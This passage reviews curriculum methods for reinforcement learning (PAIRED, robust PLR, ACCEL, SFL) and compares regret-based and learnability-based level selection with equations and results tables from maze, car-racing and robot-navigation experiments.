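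The car-racing experiments show a third way a high estimate can fail to help the protagonist. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's generator drifted towards simple tracks on which the antagonist happened to do better. The protagonist drove poorly even on these tracks, and did worse on the Formula One circuits than a student trained on uniformly random tracks. REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

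Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tracked the same failure over the course of training in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps. At 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, even though both students used the same learning algorithm and training tracks.

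These round tracks fit the description of the easiest levels that the protagonist still fails. The generator was doing what the curriculum argument predicts, but the protagonist did not learn from them. Estimated regret measures how far the protagonist is behind the antagonist, regardless of whether it is catching up, so the generator can keep earning a high reward from a track that teaches the protagonist nothing. This cannot last at the theoretical equilibrium, because the protagonist could always copy the antagonist. But in ordinary PAIRED, the protagonist never sees what the antagonist does and has to find a solution by trial and error.

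### Problems with the optimisation

Other failures come from training the generator with reinforcement learning, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* calls the "Achilles' heel" of methods like PAIRED. The generator makes 52 placements and then receives a single number, which training must use to determine which placements mattered. Some placements could not have affected that number because neither student went near them, but they still add noise to the learning signal.

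The best mazes for the generator to build also keep changing, because both students are learning. A maze that once earned a high reward may now earn nothing, and the generator can adapt only through gradual updates to its network. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the generator's reward fell as the protagonist adapted and rose again when the generator found a new weakness. PAIRED's mazes became more complex over a long run, but curating random mazes produced the same complexity with a fraction of the updates.

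The way a generator places tiles can prevent it from learning. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that went through all 169 tiles in order, choosing whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing at each one. It had the same objective as the version they kept and could place more walls, but students trained with it solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they kept. They attribute this to the untrained generator mostly building impossible mazes, on which both students score 0, so it gets no signal about how to improve.

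The last problem is a loss of variety. Mediratta and colleagues found that the entropy of the generator's policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, often collapsed before training ended, leaving it with a narrow range of designs. In their 25-wall mazes, the generator stopped using most of its walls and built sparse or even empty mazes. It had stopped exploring before it found anything better. The objective does not explain these designs, because an empty maze leaves little room for a gap between two competent students.

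### Attempts to repair PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tested remedies for the two main failures they saw. To counter the loss of variety, they added an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator and both students for keeping their choices varied. To stop the protagonist falling behind, they used behaviour cloning, in which one policy learns to imitate another. At regular intervals, they added a term to the protagonist's training loss that penalised differences between its action probabilities and the antagonist's. According to the equilibrium argument, the protagonist could copy the antagonist, and this term makes it do so. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

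The students were tested on the 20 Formula One circuits, with ten seeds per method, and on 12 mazes, with five seeds per method. In one maze experiment, the generator could place up to 25 walls. In the other, this limit varied randomly between 0 and 60. The bottom row of the table gives the best of the methods based on random levels in each comparison.

| Method | Car racing, mean return | Mazes solved, 25 walls | Mazes solved, 0–60 walls |
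|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With one-way cloning and entropy bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best random-level method | 531 (robust PLR) | 64% (robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus helped in every environment. On its own, it raised the car-racing score from 26 to 498 and roughly doubled the share of mazes solved, which suggests that much of PAIRED's poor performance came from a generator that explored too little. Dennis and colleagues had already given the generator an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.1, in their 2020 transfer experiments. Mediratta and colleagues tried to improve a version that used the settings of Jiang and colleagues, where the weight was zero, so some of the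 later evidence against PAIRED comes from a weaker configuration than the original.

An entropy bonus also makes the generator more random. With a large enough weight on the bonus, the generator would ignore regret and place objects uniformly. The best weight differed between environments (0.1 for car racing, 0.05 for mazes with 0–60 walls and 0.01 for mazes with 25 walls), so someone applying PAIRED to a new environment would have to tune it again. The bonus also doesn't always keep levels varied. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* still reports reduced variety in learned generators with high entropy settings.

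Cloning had mixed effects. In car racing, where the protagonist had fallen far behind, both versions helped, and two-way cloning with an entropy bonus gave the best result. In the 25-wall mazes, cloning without the bonus lowered the score, and the students never solved Labyrinth or Maze. Mediratta and colleagues note that the two students were already about equally good in these sparse mazes, so they had little to gain from imitation. Cloning may also do harm, because the generator learns from the difference between the students, and making them more alike weakens that signal. This could explain why two-way cloning lowered the score to 11% in the mazes with 0–60 walls, while one-way cloning raised it to 49%.

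A learned generator clearly beat selection from random levels only in car racing, with a mean return of 641 against 531 for robust PLR. The researchers had tuned their settings on three of the 20 test circuits, which might have favoured their method, but leaving those three out barely changes the result, at 639 against 525. In the mazes, the best repaired versions came within 5 to 9 percentage points of the random-level methods, which is a small difference relative to the variation between runs. The maze comparisons do not include uniform random sampling, so they don't show whether the repaired generators would beat it.

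The training budgets also differed. In the mazes with 0–60 walls, PAIRED students trained for 30,000 updates and 250 million environment steps, while ACCEL students trained for 20,000 updates and 400 million steps. Which method had the advantage depends on whether updates or simulation took more compute.

### Replacing the generator but keeping the regret estimate

Mediratta and colleagues separated PAIRED's objective from its optimisation by replacing its generator with the random edits and buffer of ACCEL, while still estimating regret from the two students. (The paper's text and pseudocode describe the method this way, but its list of settings gives a different score.) In the mazes with 0–60 walls, this version solved 50% of test trials, compared with 21% for PAIRED and 61% for ACCEL. Random edits therefore worked far better than the untuned learned generator with the same regret estimate.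 The 11-point gap to ACCEL might reflect a weakness in that estimate, but the standard error for the new version was 14 points.

A learned generator with an entropy bonus scored 52%, about the same as random editing, which therefore has no clear advantage over a well-tuned generator in these mazes. Combining random edits with Flexible PAIRED's way of choosing the antagonist lowered the score to 36%.

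In another experiment, with ten seeds, random edits with one-way cloning solved 79% of trials and ACCEL solved 75%. The 79% was the best maze result for any version of PAIRED, and this version used no learned generator. Adding an entropy bonus lowered its score to 61%. ACCEL had scored 61% on the same 12 test mazes in the five-seed experiment, 14 points lower than here, so small differences between these methods should be read cautiously.

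On a simulated two-legged walker, a harder test with more varied terrain, PAIRED with random edits again did better than ordinary PAIRED but worse than ACCEL. Adding two-way cloning and an entropy bonus let it beat ACCEL at crossing pits and stumps, but ACCEL was still better on stairs and rough ground.

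## Selecting high-regret levels from random ones

ACCEL makes random edits to levels that have already scored well, which it stores and ranks using Prioritized Level Replay (PLR). PLR selects which levels the student should play again from those supplied by a random sampler. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed it for video games that build each level from a random seed, so a training program can replay a level but cannot choose what is in it.

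### How PLR chooses a level

PLR keeps a buffer of up to K levels, each with a score and a record of when the student last played it. Every training episode follows the same steps:

1. With probability p, the replay rate, PLR picks a level from the buffer. Otherwise it draws a new random level.
2. The student plays the level and trains on the result.
3. PLR scores the level from that episode. If the level was already in the buffer, the new score replaces the old one.
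4. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the new level takes the place of the stored level that PLR is least likely to replay, but only if the new one has the higher score.

The score is meant to estimate how much the student could still learn from a level. The original version measured the average error in the student's predictions of its own return. These errors should be largest on levels the student is just beginning to solve, because a student that always fails or always succeeds on a level soon learns to predict the result.

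When PLR replays a level, it picks level i from the buffer with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_S(i) + ρ × P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rank(i))^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank(j))^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

The first part, P_S, favours levels with high scores. The highest-scoring level has rank 1, and a lower temperature β concentrates the choice more on the top ranks. The second part, P_C, favours stale levels, which the student has not played for a long time. Here c is the number of episodes so far, and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i. The weight ρ sets the balance between the two parts.

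These settings can make replay heavily favor one level. In the 2021 maze experiments, β and ρ were both 0.3 and the buffer held 4,000 levels. The top-ranked level then has about 87% of the probability in P_S and the second about 9%, so roughly six in ten replays use the top-ranked level. If the student is learning, that level soon loses its top rank, because every replay updates its score.

PLR includes a staleness term because a level's score reflects the student's ability when it last played that level. A maze that looked useless early in training may now be the right difficulty for the student, but PLR cannot detect this until the student plays it again.

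In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, training on 200 levels of each game and testing on unseen ones. Sampling by score alone or by staleness alone did considerably worse than sampling the same levels uniformly. Combining the two raised test returns by 28% on average, with significant gains in 10 games. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* used the same mixture of rank and staleness in 2026.

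The Procgen result concerns the order in which a student revisits a fixed set of levels. Two grid-world tasks came closer to testing unlimited random levels. In one, PLR with only 6,000 training levels achieved a higher mean test return than uniform sampling from all of the roughly 4 billion. In the other, PLR drew from the full distribution and did better than uniform sampling with most buffer sizes, but not with a buffer of 500 levels. Each of these results comes from three runs.

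### Scoring random levels without training on them

PLR had no theory behind it at first. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues, now including PAIRED co-creator Michael Dennis, developed a theory for it and changed the algorithm to fit. They replaced the original score with estimates of regret and stopped training the student on new random levels. In this version, called robust PLR, the student still plays each new level so that the algorithm can score it, but updates its policy only on replayed levels.

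At a replay rate of 0.5, the student learns from only half of the episodes it plays and makes half as many updates. This looks wasteful, but the justification comes from a three-player game.

### The dual curriculum game

In the dual curriculum game, a student faces two teachers. The first teacher picks the level with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The student maximises its expected return over this mixture, while each teacher maximises its own utility. In PLR, the first teacher is the buffer, which in theory picks the levels with the highest regret. The second is the random sampler, whose utility is the same for every level.

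Theorem 1 describes what happens at a Nash equilibrium of this game. Let B be the largest possible difference between the two teachers' utilities. The student's policy and the mixture of levels then form an approximate equilibrium of a simpler game with only one teacher, meaning that neither player could gain more than a fixed amount by changing strategy. This amount is 2B(1 − p) if the one teacher is the first, and 2Bp if it is the second. For a single teacher that maximises the weighted sum of both utilities, it is 2Bp(1 − p). (The proof also uses B as a limit on how much a policy's return can vary between levels, so B has to cover the range of returns as well.)

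Corollary 1 applies the theorem to PLR. If R* is the smallest achievable worst-case regret and returns lie between 0 and 1, then at equilibrium

largest regret of the student ≤ R* + 2(1 − p)

This is because a policy's average return on the whole mixture differs from its average on the first teacher's levels by at most 1 − p, the random sampler's share of the mixture. The student's policy is the best one on the mixture. Removing the random levels can lower its average by up to 1 − p and raise a rival policy's by the same amount, so no rival can be more than 2(1 − p) better on the first teacher's levels. Those are the levels where the student's regret is largest. A minimax-regret policy would have an average regret of at most R* on them, so the student's average regret there is at most R* + 2(1 − p).

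The inequality in the corollary's formula is reversed. It gives the student's largest regret as at least R* − 2(1 − p), which is true of every policy because R* is the smallest possible worst-case regret. The same formula appears in the appendix and in Minqi Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), but the proof in both supports the upper bound, as does the corollary's wording.

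The bound is tighter at higher replay rates. At 0.95, the student's worst-case regret is within 0.1 of the optimum. At 0.5, the bound allows a gap of 1, which is the largest regret possible when returns lie between 0 and 1, so any student would satisfy it. Jiang and colleagues used a replay rate of 0.5 for PLR in both of their main experiments.

They also give an example, with a replay rate of 0.5, in which training on random levels does harm. It has two special levels and many ordinary ones. Two risky policies each earn 1 on one of the special levels and 0 everywhere else. Two cautious policies each earn slightly more than 0.5 on one special level, 0 on the other, and slightly more than 0.25 on every ordinary level. Choosing between the risky policies at random limits regret best, with a regret of 0.5 on each special level.

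In the dual curriculum game, the buffer alternates between the special levels, while the random sampler almost always draws ordinary ones. A risky policy averages 0.25 over all of training, and a cautious policy averages slightly more. The student therefore mixes the two cautious policies, and its regret on the special levels is almost 0.75. This is about 0.25 above the optimum, a quarter of the excess the bound allows. The excess would shrink in proportion as the share of random levels in training fell.

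Robust PLR trains the student only on the first teacher's levels, so the gap disappears no matter how many extra episodes the algorithm uses for scoring.

The same reasoning applies to REPAIRED, which combines PLR and PAIRED. PAIRED's learned generator replaces the random sampler, and the protagonist and antagonist each have their own buffer. Both students play each new level without training on it, which gives the generator its reward, and then train on levels from their buffers. Both teachers maximise regret, so they have the same utility and B is 0. The protagonist therefore has a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium (Corollary 2).

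### Where the algorithm departs from the game

These guarantees apply at an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues say they have no proof that training reaches one. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a method that provably converges in the zero-sum setting.

The first teacher in the proof can also pick any level, whereas the buffer contains only levels that the sampler has drawn. In the maze experiments, a run of 250 million steps contains about a million rollouts of 256 steps, and about half of these are on new levels. The buffer is therefore filled from roughly half a million mazes, while about 10^34 mazes with 25 walls are possible. If the student's worst mazes are not among those sampled, robust PLR cannot train on them, and no one could tell from its buffer that they exist.

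The buffer also doesn't always replay the highest-regret level it holds. Staleness decides 30% of replays in the mazes, and it decided most of them in the car-racing experiments, where ρ was 0.7. By a similar calculation, a racing run draws about 20,000 random tracks and the buffer has room for 8,000, so the selection there is quite weak. The theorem gives a good reason to keep unselected levels out of training, but it can't show that a practical algorithm gets close to minimax regret, and the only evidence for that comes from the experiments.

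### The maze experiment of 2021

Jiang and colleagues trained students on mazes with up to 25 walls for 250 million steps, with ten runs per method. They tested every student 100 times on each of eight kinds of maze. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal. Most individual figures have a standard error of about 0.1.

| Test maze | Uniform sampling | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
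|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

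Selection helped most in mazes with long passages and dead ends. Students trained by uniform sampling never solved Maze or Maze2, where an agent has to back out of wrong turns, while those trained with robust PLR solved them about half the time. In the two mazes made of rooms, uniform sampling did as well as robust PLR. The robust PLR students had learned to roughly follow the wall on their right. This strategy works reliably in many mazes but would be little use among a few scattered walls.

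Comparing REPAIRED with robust PLR is the most direct test of a learned generator. Both select levels by estimated regret and train only on replayed ones, and they differ mainly in where new levels come from. Robust PLR, which samples new levels randomly, did better, with a mean of 0.6 against 0.4. Adding a buffer to PAIRED improved it significantly, but only enough to match plain uniform sampling. One possible reason is that the generator had little chance to learn. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, REPAIRED used a replay rate of 0.95, so only about one episode in twenty produced a new level and a reward for the generator.

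Jiang and colleagues also report that their PLR and robust PLR students overtook PAIRED's published results, which took 3 billion training steps, well before reaching 250 million steps. The evidence is strongest on Maze, where Dennis and colleagues reported 18% for PAIRED. The advantage does not hold on Labyrinth, where they reported 40%, which is higher than PLR's 0.3 in the table and within the error of robust PLR's 0.5.

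The evidence that robust PLR improves on PLR is weaker here than the theory might suggest. After 250 million steps each, robust PLR's mean of 0.6 and PLR's mean of 0.5 are within each other's error. The difference became significant when Jiang and colleagues trained robust PLR for 500 million steps, which gave it as many gradient updates as PLR and raised its mean to 0.7. This comparison is fair if gradient updates take most of the compute, but it gives robust PLR twice as much simulation.

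A run took about 40 hours with uniform sampling, 100 with either version of PLR and 160 with PAIRED or REPAIRED. In the time PLR needed for 250 million steps, uniform sampling could have done more than 600 million. The 25-wall experiment doesn't show how uniform sampling would have scored after that many steps.

With up to 50 walls, selection helped much less. After 500 million steps, uniform sampling and all the methods with a buffer solved most of the test mazes almost every time. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, where the methods still did not differ much. Jiang and colleagues chose the 25-wall setting for their main results because the methods differed more clearly there, so those results come from a case where selection could help.

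### Twenty Formula One circuits

In the car-racing experiment, the student saw the track as an image from above and controlled steering, acceleration and braking. It earned a share of 1,000 points for each new piece of track it reached and lost 0.1 points at every time step, so even a poor driver got regular feedback. After 5 million training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested ten students per method on copies of 20 real circuits, with ten attempts on each.

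| Circuit | Uniform sampling | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 458 | 67 | 415 | 561 | 712 |
| Netherlands | 328 | 70 | 307 | 418 | 419 |
| USA | 263 | −119 | 120 | 243 | 381 |
| China | 115 | −101 | 7 | 84 | 228 |
| Mean of all 20 | 341 | 19 | 293 | 408 | 534 |

The evidence for robust PLR is much stronger here. It had the highest mean return on every circuit, although it led PLR by only one point in the Netherlands. Overall, it did significantly better than PLR (p < 0.001), despite making half as many gradient updates over the same number of environment steps. Both versions used the same score and settings, so the gain must come from no longer training on unselected tracks. Results on the China and USA circuits, where returns were lowest, suggest why this matters, since ordinary PLR did no better than uniform sampling there and robust PLR clearly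 did.

Robust PLR also had higher minimum returns on many of the circuits, where the minimum is the worst of each student's ten attempts. The minimum is closer than the mean to what minimax regret is supposed to improve, but it covers only 20 chosen circuits, and a search might find levels where the students do worse.

For comparison, the researchers tested AttentionAgent, then the leading agent for this driving task. It averaged 477 after 8.2 billion training steps. A standard PPO student trained on well-chosen tracks did better with a small fraction of that training. The researchers had only one trained copy of AttentionAgent to test.

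REPAIRED drifted less towards simple tracks than PAIRED and scored far higher, but it still scored below uniform sampling. A buffer can select only from the levels it receives, and the random sampler supplied better levels than the learned generator did.

Jiang and colleagues tuned their methods on three of the test mazes and three of the test circuits, but leaving those out hardly changes the results. On the other 17 circuits, robust PLR averages 525 and uniform sampling 340. The range of generator settings they tried does more to limit what the results show about learned generators in general. In car racing, they tested an entropy bonus of 0 or 0.01, well below the 0.1 that Mediratta and colleagues used when their version of PAIRED overtook robust PLR. The 2021 experiments therefore show that curating random levels beats a generator that explores poorly. In the mazes, random curation has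 also kept its lead over the repaired versions of the generator, though by a smaller margin.

### Later comparisons with uniform sampling

The advantage of selecting among random levels over sampling them uniformly has been harder to reproduce. In *JaxUED*, Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) rewrote the main methods in a faster framework and ran each ten times on the maze task, giving uniform sampling and both versions of PLR the same 246 million environment steps. With up to 60 walls, uniform sampling solved 69% of test mazes, PLR 72% and robust PLR 66%. With up to 25 walls, the setting in which selection had helped in 2021, uniform sampling solved 54%, PLR 47% and robust PLR 46%.

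The standard deviations between runs were around 10 percentage points, so these figures do not establish that selection does harm. But they show no sign of the 2021 ranking among the random methods. PAIRED was again far behind in the 25-wall mazes, at 17%. The 2021 finding that an untuned learned generator fails has held up better than the finding that selection helps.

Selection can still make a large difference when the random draws are poor. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) trained agents on pairs of a level and a task. When the sampler drew the two independently, robust PLR did far better than uniform sampling on the hardest pairs, as measured by CVaR. But uniform sampling was slightly ahead when the sampler took the level into account in choosing the task, because this better sampler removed much of the need for selection.

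A better way to score levels may also help. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) kept PLR's random sampler, buffer, ranks and staleness but scored each level by how much a trial update on it would change the student's network. On unfamiliar mazes, the average result over the middle half of the runs and tests was 0.964, against 0.808 for the strongest earlier method tested.

### Why random search might be enough

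Jiang and colleagues conjecture that regret in some environments depends on only a few of a level's parameters. This would explain why random draws can, surprisingly, compete with a generator trained to find the student's weaknesses. Suppose a level has 100 parameters and the student's regret is high whenever two particular ones are in the top tenth of their range. On average, one random level in 100 will have high regret, whatever the other 98 parameters are. A generator trained by reinforcement learning would have to learn from a noisy reward which two parameters matter, but random search can find these levels without that information.

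Random search with a buffer can also react faster than a generator whose network changes gradually. When the student masters a level, the level's score falls at the next replay and another level moves up the ranking.

The conjecture fits the results, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it directly, for example by varying how many parameters affect regret or measuring how regret changes with each one. A generator that explored too little would have produced the same ranking of methods, and the later success of a larger entropy bonus in car racing suggests that this was at least part of the explanation there. A racing track also has only 12 control points, so its space is fairly small, and success there is weak evidence about spaces with hundreds of relevant parameters.

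If ten parameters had to be in the top tenth of their range instead of two, only one random level in 10 billion would qualify. A buffer cannot make up for this, since it has nothing to store until the sampler finds such a level. Jiang and colleagues expect improvements to the sampler to matter most in complex, higher-dimensional environments, where random search may find nothing useful. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* adds that regret on the stored levels falls as the student improves on them, so the sampler has to keep finding new, harder levels. ACCEL edits levels for this reason.

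## Whether the selection scores measure regret

The guarantee for robust PLR assumes that the buffer replays the levels with the highest regret. True regret is rarely known, so practical methods rank levels by a substitute score built from quantities that PPO already computes.

### Positive value loss and MaxMC

The two usual scores compare returns with the predictions of the student's value network. Let V(s_t) be the return that the network predicts from the state at step t. The prediction error at that step is

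δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Jiang and colleagues proposed two estimates of regret for an episode of T steps:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 )

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) )

Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from each step to the end of the episode, with a setting λ that gives later errors less weight. It then replaces negative sums with 0 and averages the rest over the episode. If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each sum is simply the return from step t onwards minus V(s_t). PVL is then the average amount by which the student beat its own predictions. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses R_max instead, the highest return from any attempt at the level so far. (In car racing, where rewards arrive throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues compared R_max only with the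 prediction at the start.)

Neither formula contains the best possible return. Jiang and colleagues warned that PVL is highly biased, because it depends on the student's current policy, which may be poor. MaxMC removes some of this bias, but R_max is only the return from the student's best attempt, and V can still be wrong.

Suppose three solvable levels each have a best possible return of 0.9. Reward comes only at the end of an episode, the network's prediction stays the same throughout, and γ and λ are both 1. The PVL figures below are averages over many episodes.

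| Student's results | Predicted return | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gets 0.9 half the time, otherwise 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Always gets 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first prediction is wrong, but that error makes PVL rank the level the student has mastered above the other two. MaxMC puts the half-solved level slightly ahead. If the network had predicted 0.4 for the mastered level instead of 0.5, MaxMC would have ranked that level first too.

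Both scores are 0 on the third level, where regret is highest, because none of the student's attempts shows that a better return is possible. An unsolvable level would also score 0, so the scores keep unsolvable levels out of the buffer, but they also keep out solvable levels that the student has never solved.

More training does not always correct a wrong prediction. If the student sees only its immediate surroundings, an easy level and a hard one can look the same at the start. The network can then do no better than predict the average of the two, so the easy level keeps a positive score no matter how often the student solves it.

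### What the buffers contained

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, their simulation of a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal on a map 11 metres across without hitting a wall. The robot observes the distance to obstacles within 6 metres, the direction of the goal and its own speed, so its value network has to predict the return without seeing the map.

The test used the best agent from PLR with MaxMC. The agent played random levels until 2,500 had been collected, with 250 in each of ten bins for success rates from 0 to 1. It then played these levels again, and the test compared the scores with its success rates.

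Regret on a solvable level is roughly the failure rate, 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a good estimate of regret should fall as p rises. MaxMC instead correlated slightly and positively with p, which favours levels the agent can already solve. It did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p). PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as half-solved ones.

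The study's correlation coefficients measure the linear relationship between each score and the success rate. This tests for regret reasonably well but for learnability poorly, because learnability rises and then falls as success increases. Even a perfect measure of learnability would have a linear correlation of about zero across evenly filled bins, so the plots are better evidence of whether a score tracks learnability. The test also covers only one trained agent, and the lowest bin may include unsolvable levels, where regret is 0.

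The contents of the buffers are more direct evidence. The table gives averages over the whole of training, from three runs per method.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, scored by PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, scored by MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored by PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, scored by MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| All random levels that SFL drew | 69% | 0.01 |
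| Levels that SFL selected | 59% | 0.22 |

The students had already mastered most of the levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers. The same was largely true of the 50 highest-scoring levels. PLR's levels were no more learnable than randomly drawn levels and had a higher success rate, although this comparison is rough because a different student played the random levels.

A solvable level that the student never solves has a learnability of 0 and the highest possible regret, so low learnability alone would not prove that the scores fail to find regret. But these students rarely failed. With ACCEL and MaxMC, the failure rate was 3%, so average regret in the buffer, measured as lost successes, was at most about 0.03. This buffer held mostly levels with almost nothing left to learn, rather than the student's worst levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor value prediction in a task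 where the robot sees so little.

### Why p(1 − p)

Rutherford and colleagues justify learnability, p(1 − p), as an expected improvement. In a task that gives reward only for reaching the goal, p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the most that the success rate can still rise.

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the variance of a single attempt's outcome. If X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then X² = X, so the variance is E[X²] − E[X]² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

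A simple model of learning also gives p(1 − p). If one parameter x controls the success rate through a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then the slope of the curve is dp/dx = p(1 − p). A small increase in x therefore raises the success rate about 25 times as fast at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Real networks have many parameters that affect many levels at once, so the model suggests but does not prove that levels the agent solves about half the time are useful.

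On a solvable level where the student's success rate is p, regret is 1 − p and learnability is p(1 − p). The two scores differ most on levels that the student never solves. For example, if a mouse always runs to the empty corner and never finds the cheese, the level has the highest possible regret but a learnability of 0. Selecting levels by learnability therefore has no minimax-regret guarantee, even in theory.

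### Selecting random levels by learnability

Like PLR, SFL draws all of its candidate levels at random. To score each one, it runs the current policy for long enough to estimate a success rate, rather than for a single episode as PLR does. It also replaces the whole buffer at regular intervals, so its scores never get very old.

Scoring levels this way takes a lot of simulation. In JaxNav, SFL drew 5,000 levels every 50 updates, ran the policy for 2,000 steps on each and trained only on the 100 most learnable. Scoring therefore took 10 million steps for every 6.6 million steps of training. In the mazes, SFL drew 25,000 levels every 100 updates, and scoring took 50 million steps for every 6.6 million of training, but only 2.2 seconds of a 38-second round.

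Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with PLR and ACCEL in four settings. One was XLand-Minigrid, a grid world where each task has its own goal and rules for how objects interact. They could not use ACCEL there because it edits levels, and the tasks come from a database of 3 million.

| Setting | Runs per method | Equal budget of | Result for SFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | Running time | Higher CVaR for a wide range of α |
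| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | PPO updates | Higher success on random and hand-made levels |
| Minigrid mazes with up to 60 walls | 10 | PPO updates | Higher CVaR, similar success on hand-made mazes |
| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | Running time | Higher CVaR and mean return |

With one robot, the researchers gave SFL fewer updates so that its running time matched ACCEL's. With four robots, an SFL run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL on the same type of graphics card. More tuning doesn't explain SFL's lead, since in JaxNav the researchers used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

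The maze result is the weakest of the four. SFL's advantage was on the worst random levels, which come from the same distribution that SFL searches, and it did not clearly carry over to hand-made mazes. On random mazes with at most 30 walls, all the methods were close, and the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL did slightly better on the worst levels. In JaxNav, SFL kept its lead even with half the usual limit on obstacles. Its most learnable levels made the robot steer around many corners, but they had only slightly longer paths than PLR's and slightly fewer walls, so counting walls would not have identified them.

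SFL differs from PLR in more than its score, so Rutherford and colleagues swapped scores between the methods. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved PLR and ACCEL, and replacing learnability with PVL made SFL worse. This is good evidence that the score matters. But SFL with learnability still beat every other combination, so how it draws and refreshes levels probably also helped.

### Selection with true regret

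If PLR and ACCEL choose poor levels, the cause could be inaccurate estimates of regret or the use of regret itself. To find out which, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle, a method that uses information a designer would not normally have. It followed SFL's procedure in single-robot JaxNav but drew only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret on those levels.

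The oracle was the only method to match SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-made ones. This suggests that regret is a sound objective for selecting levels and that the usual estimates of it fail. But the oracle depends heavily on knowing which levels are solvable. Without this filter, the same score performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels, where 1 − p is always 1.

The oracle's score measures failures but not slow successes, so it is not quite the regret in Theorem 2. The oracle also had an accurate success rate from SFL's long rollouts, which PLR doesn't have. Because the oracle only matched SFL, the experiment can't show whether regret or learnability is the better target.

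Monette and colleagues found stronger support for regret in mazes, where they could compute it exactly. Their method, NCC, gives each level in the buffer a probability and uses gradient steps to shift probability towards higher-scoring levels. Over ten runs, NCC with true regret did much better on the worst solvable mazes than any other method they tested, including SFL and NCC with learnability. Each run took about an hour, roughly twice as long as with SFL.

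However, they also report that PLR performed no better with the true regret than with MaxMC, which suggests that poor estimates are not the only problem. In these mazes, accurate scores helped only when the rest of the algorithm could make good use of them. In the goal-misgeneralisation experiments, using exact optima made ACCEL robust to much rarer levels in Keys and Chests, which suggests that the benefit also depends on how poor the estimates are.

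### Better estimates of regret

In January 2026, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduced Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) and DEGen, a learned generator that uses MNA. PVL is high when the student does better than predicted. The paper argues that the score should instead be high when the student does worse than predicted, because that is what usually happens on a hard level.

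MNA starts from a lower bound on regret. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and V is accurate. After any number of steps t, the student has collected some rewards and can expect a further V(s_t) from its current policy. Another policy could repeat the same actions up to that point and then continue as the student normally would. The best possible return is therefore at least as high as the best such total along the episode:

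regret ≥ max over t of [ r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(t−1) r_{t−1} + γ^t V(s_t) ] − V(s_0)

The practical score replaces V(s_0) with an estimate based on what happened over the next n steps:

G_t(n) = max over j ≤ n of [ rewards over j steps + γ^j V(s_{t+j}) ] − [ rewards over n steps + γ^n V(s_{t+n}) ]

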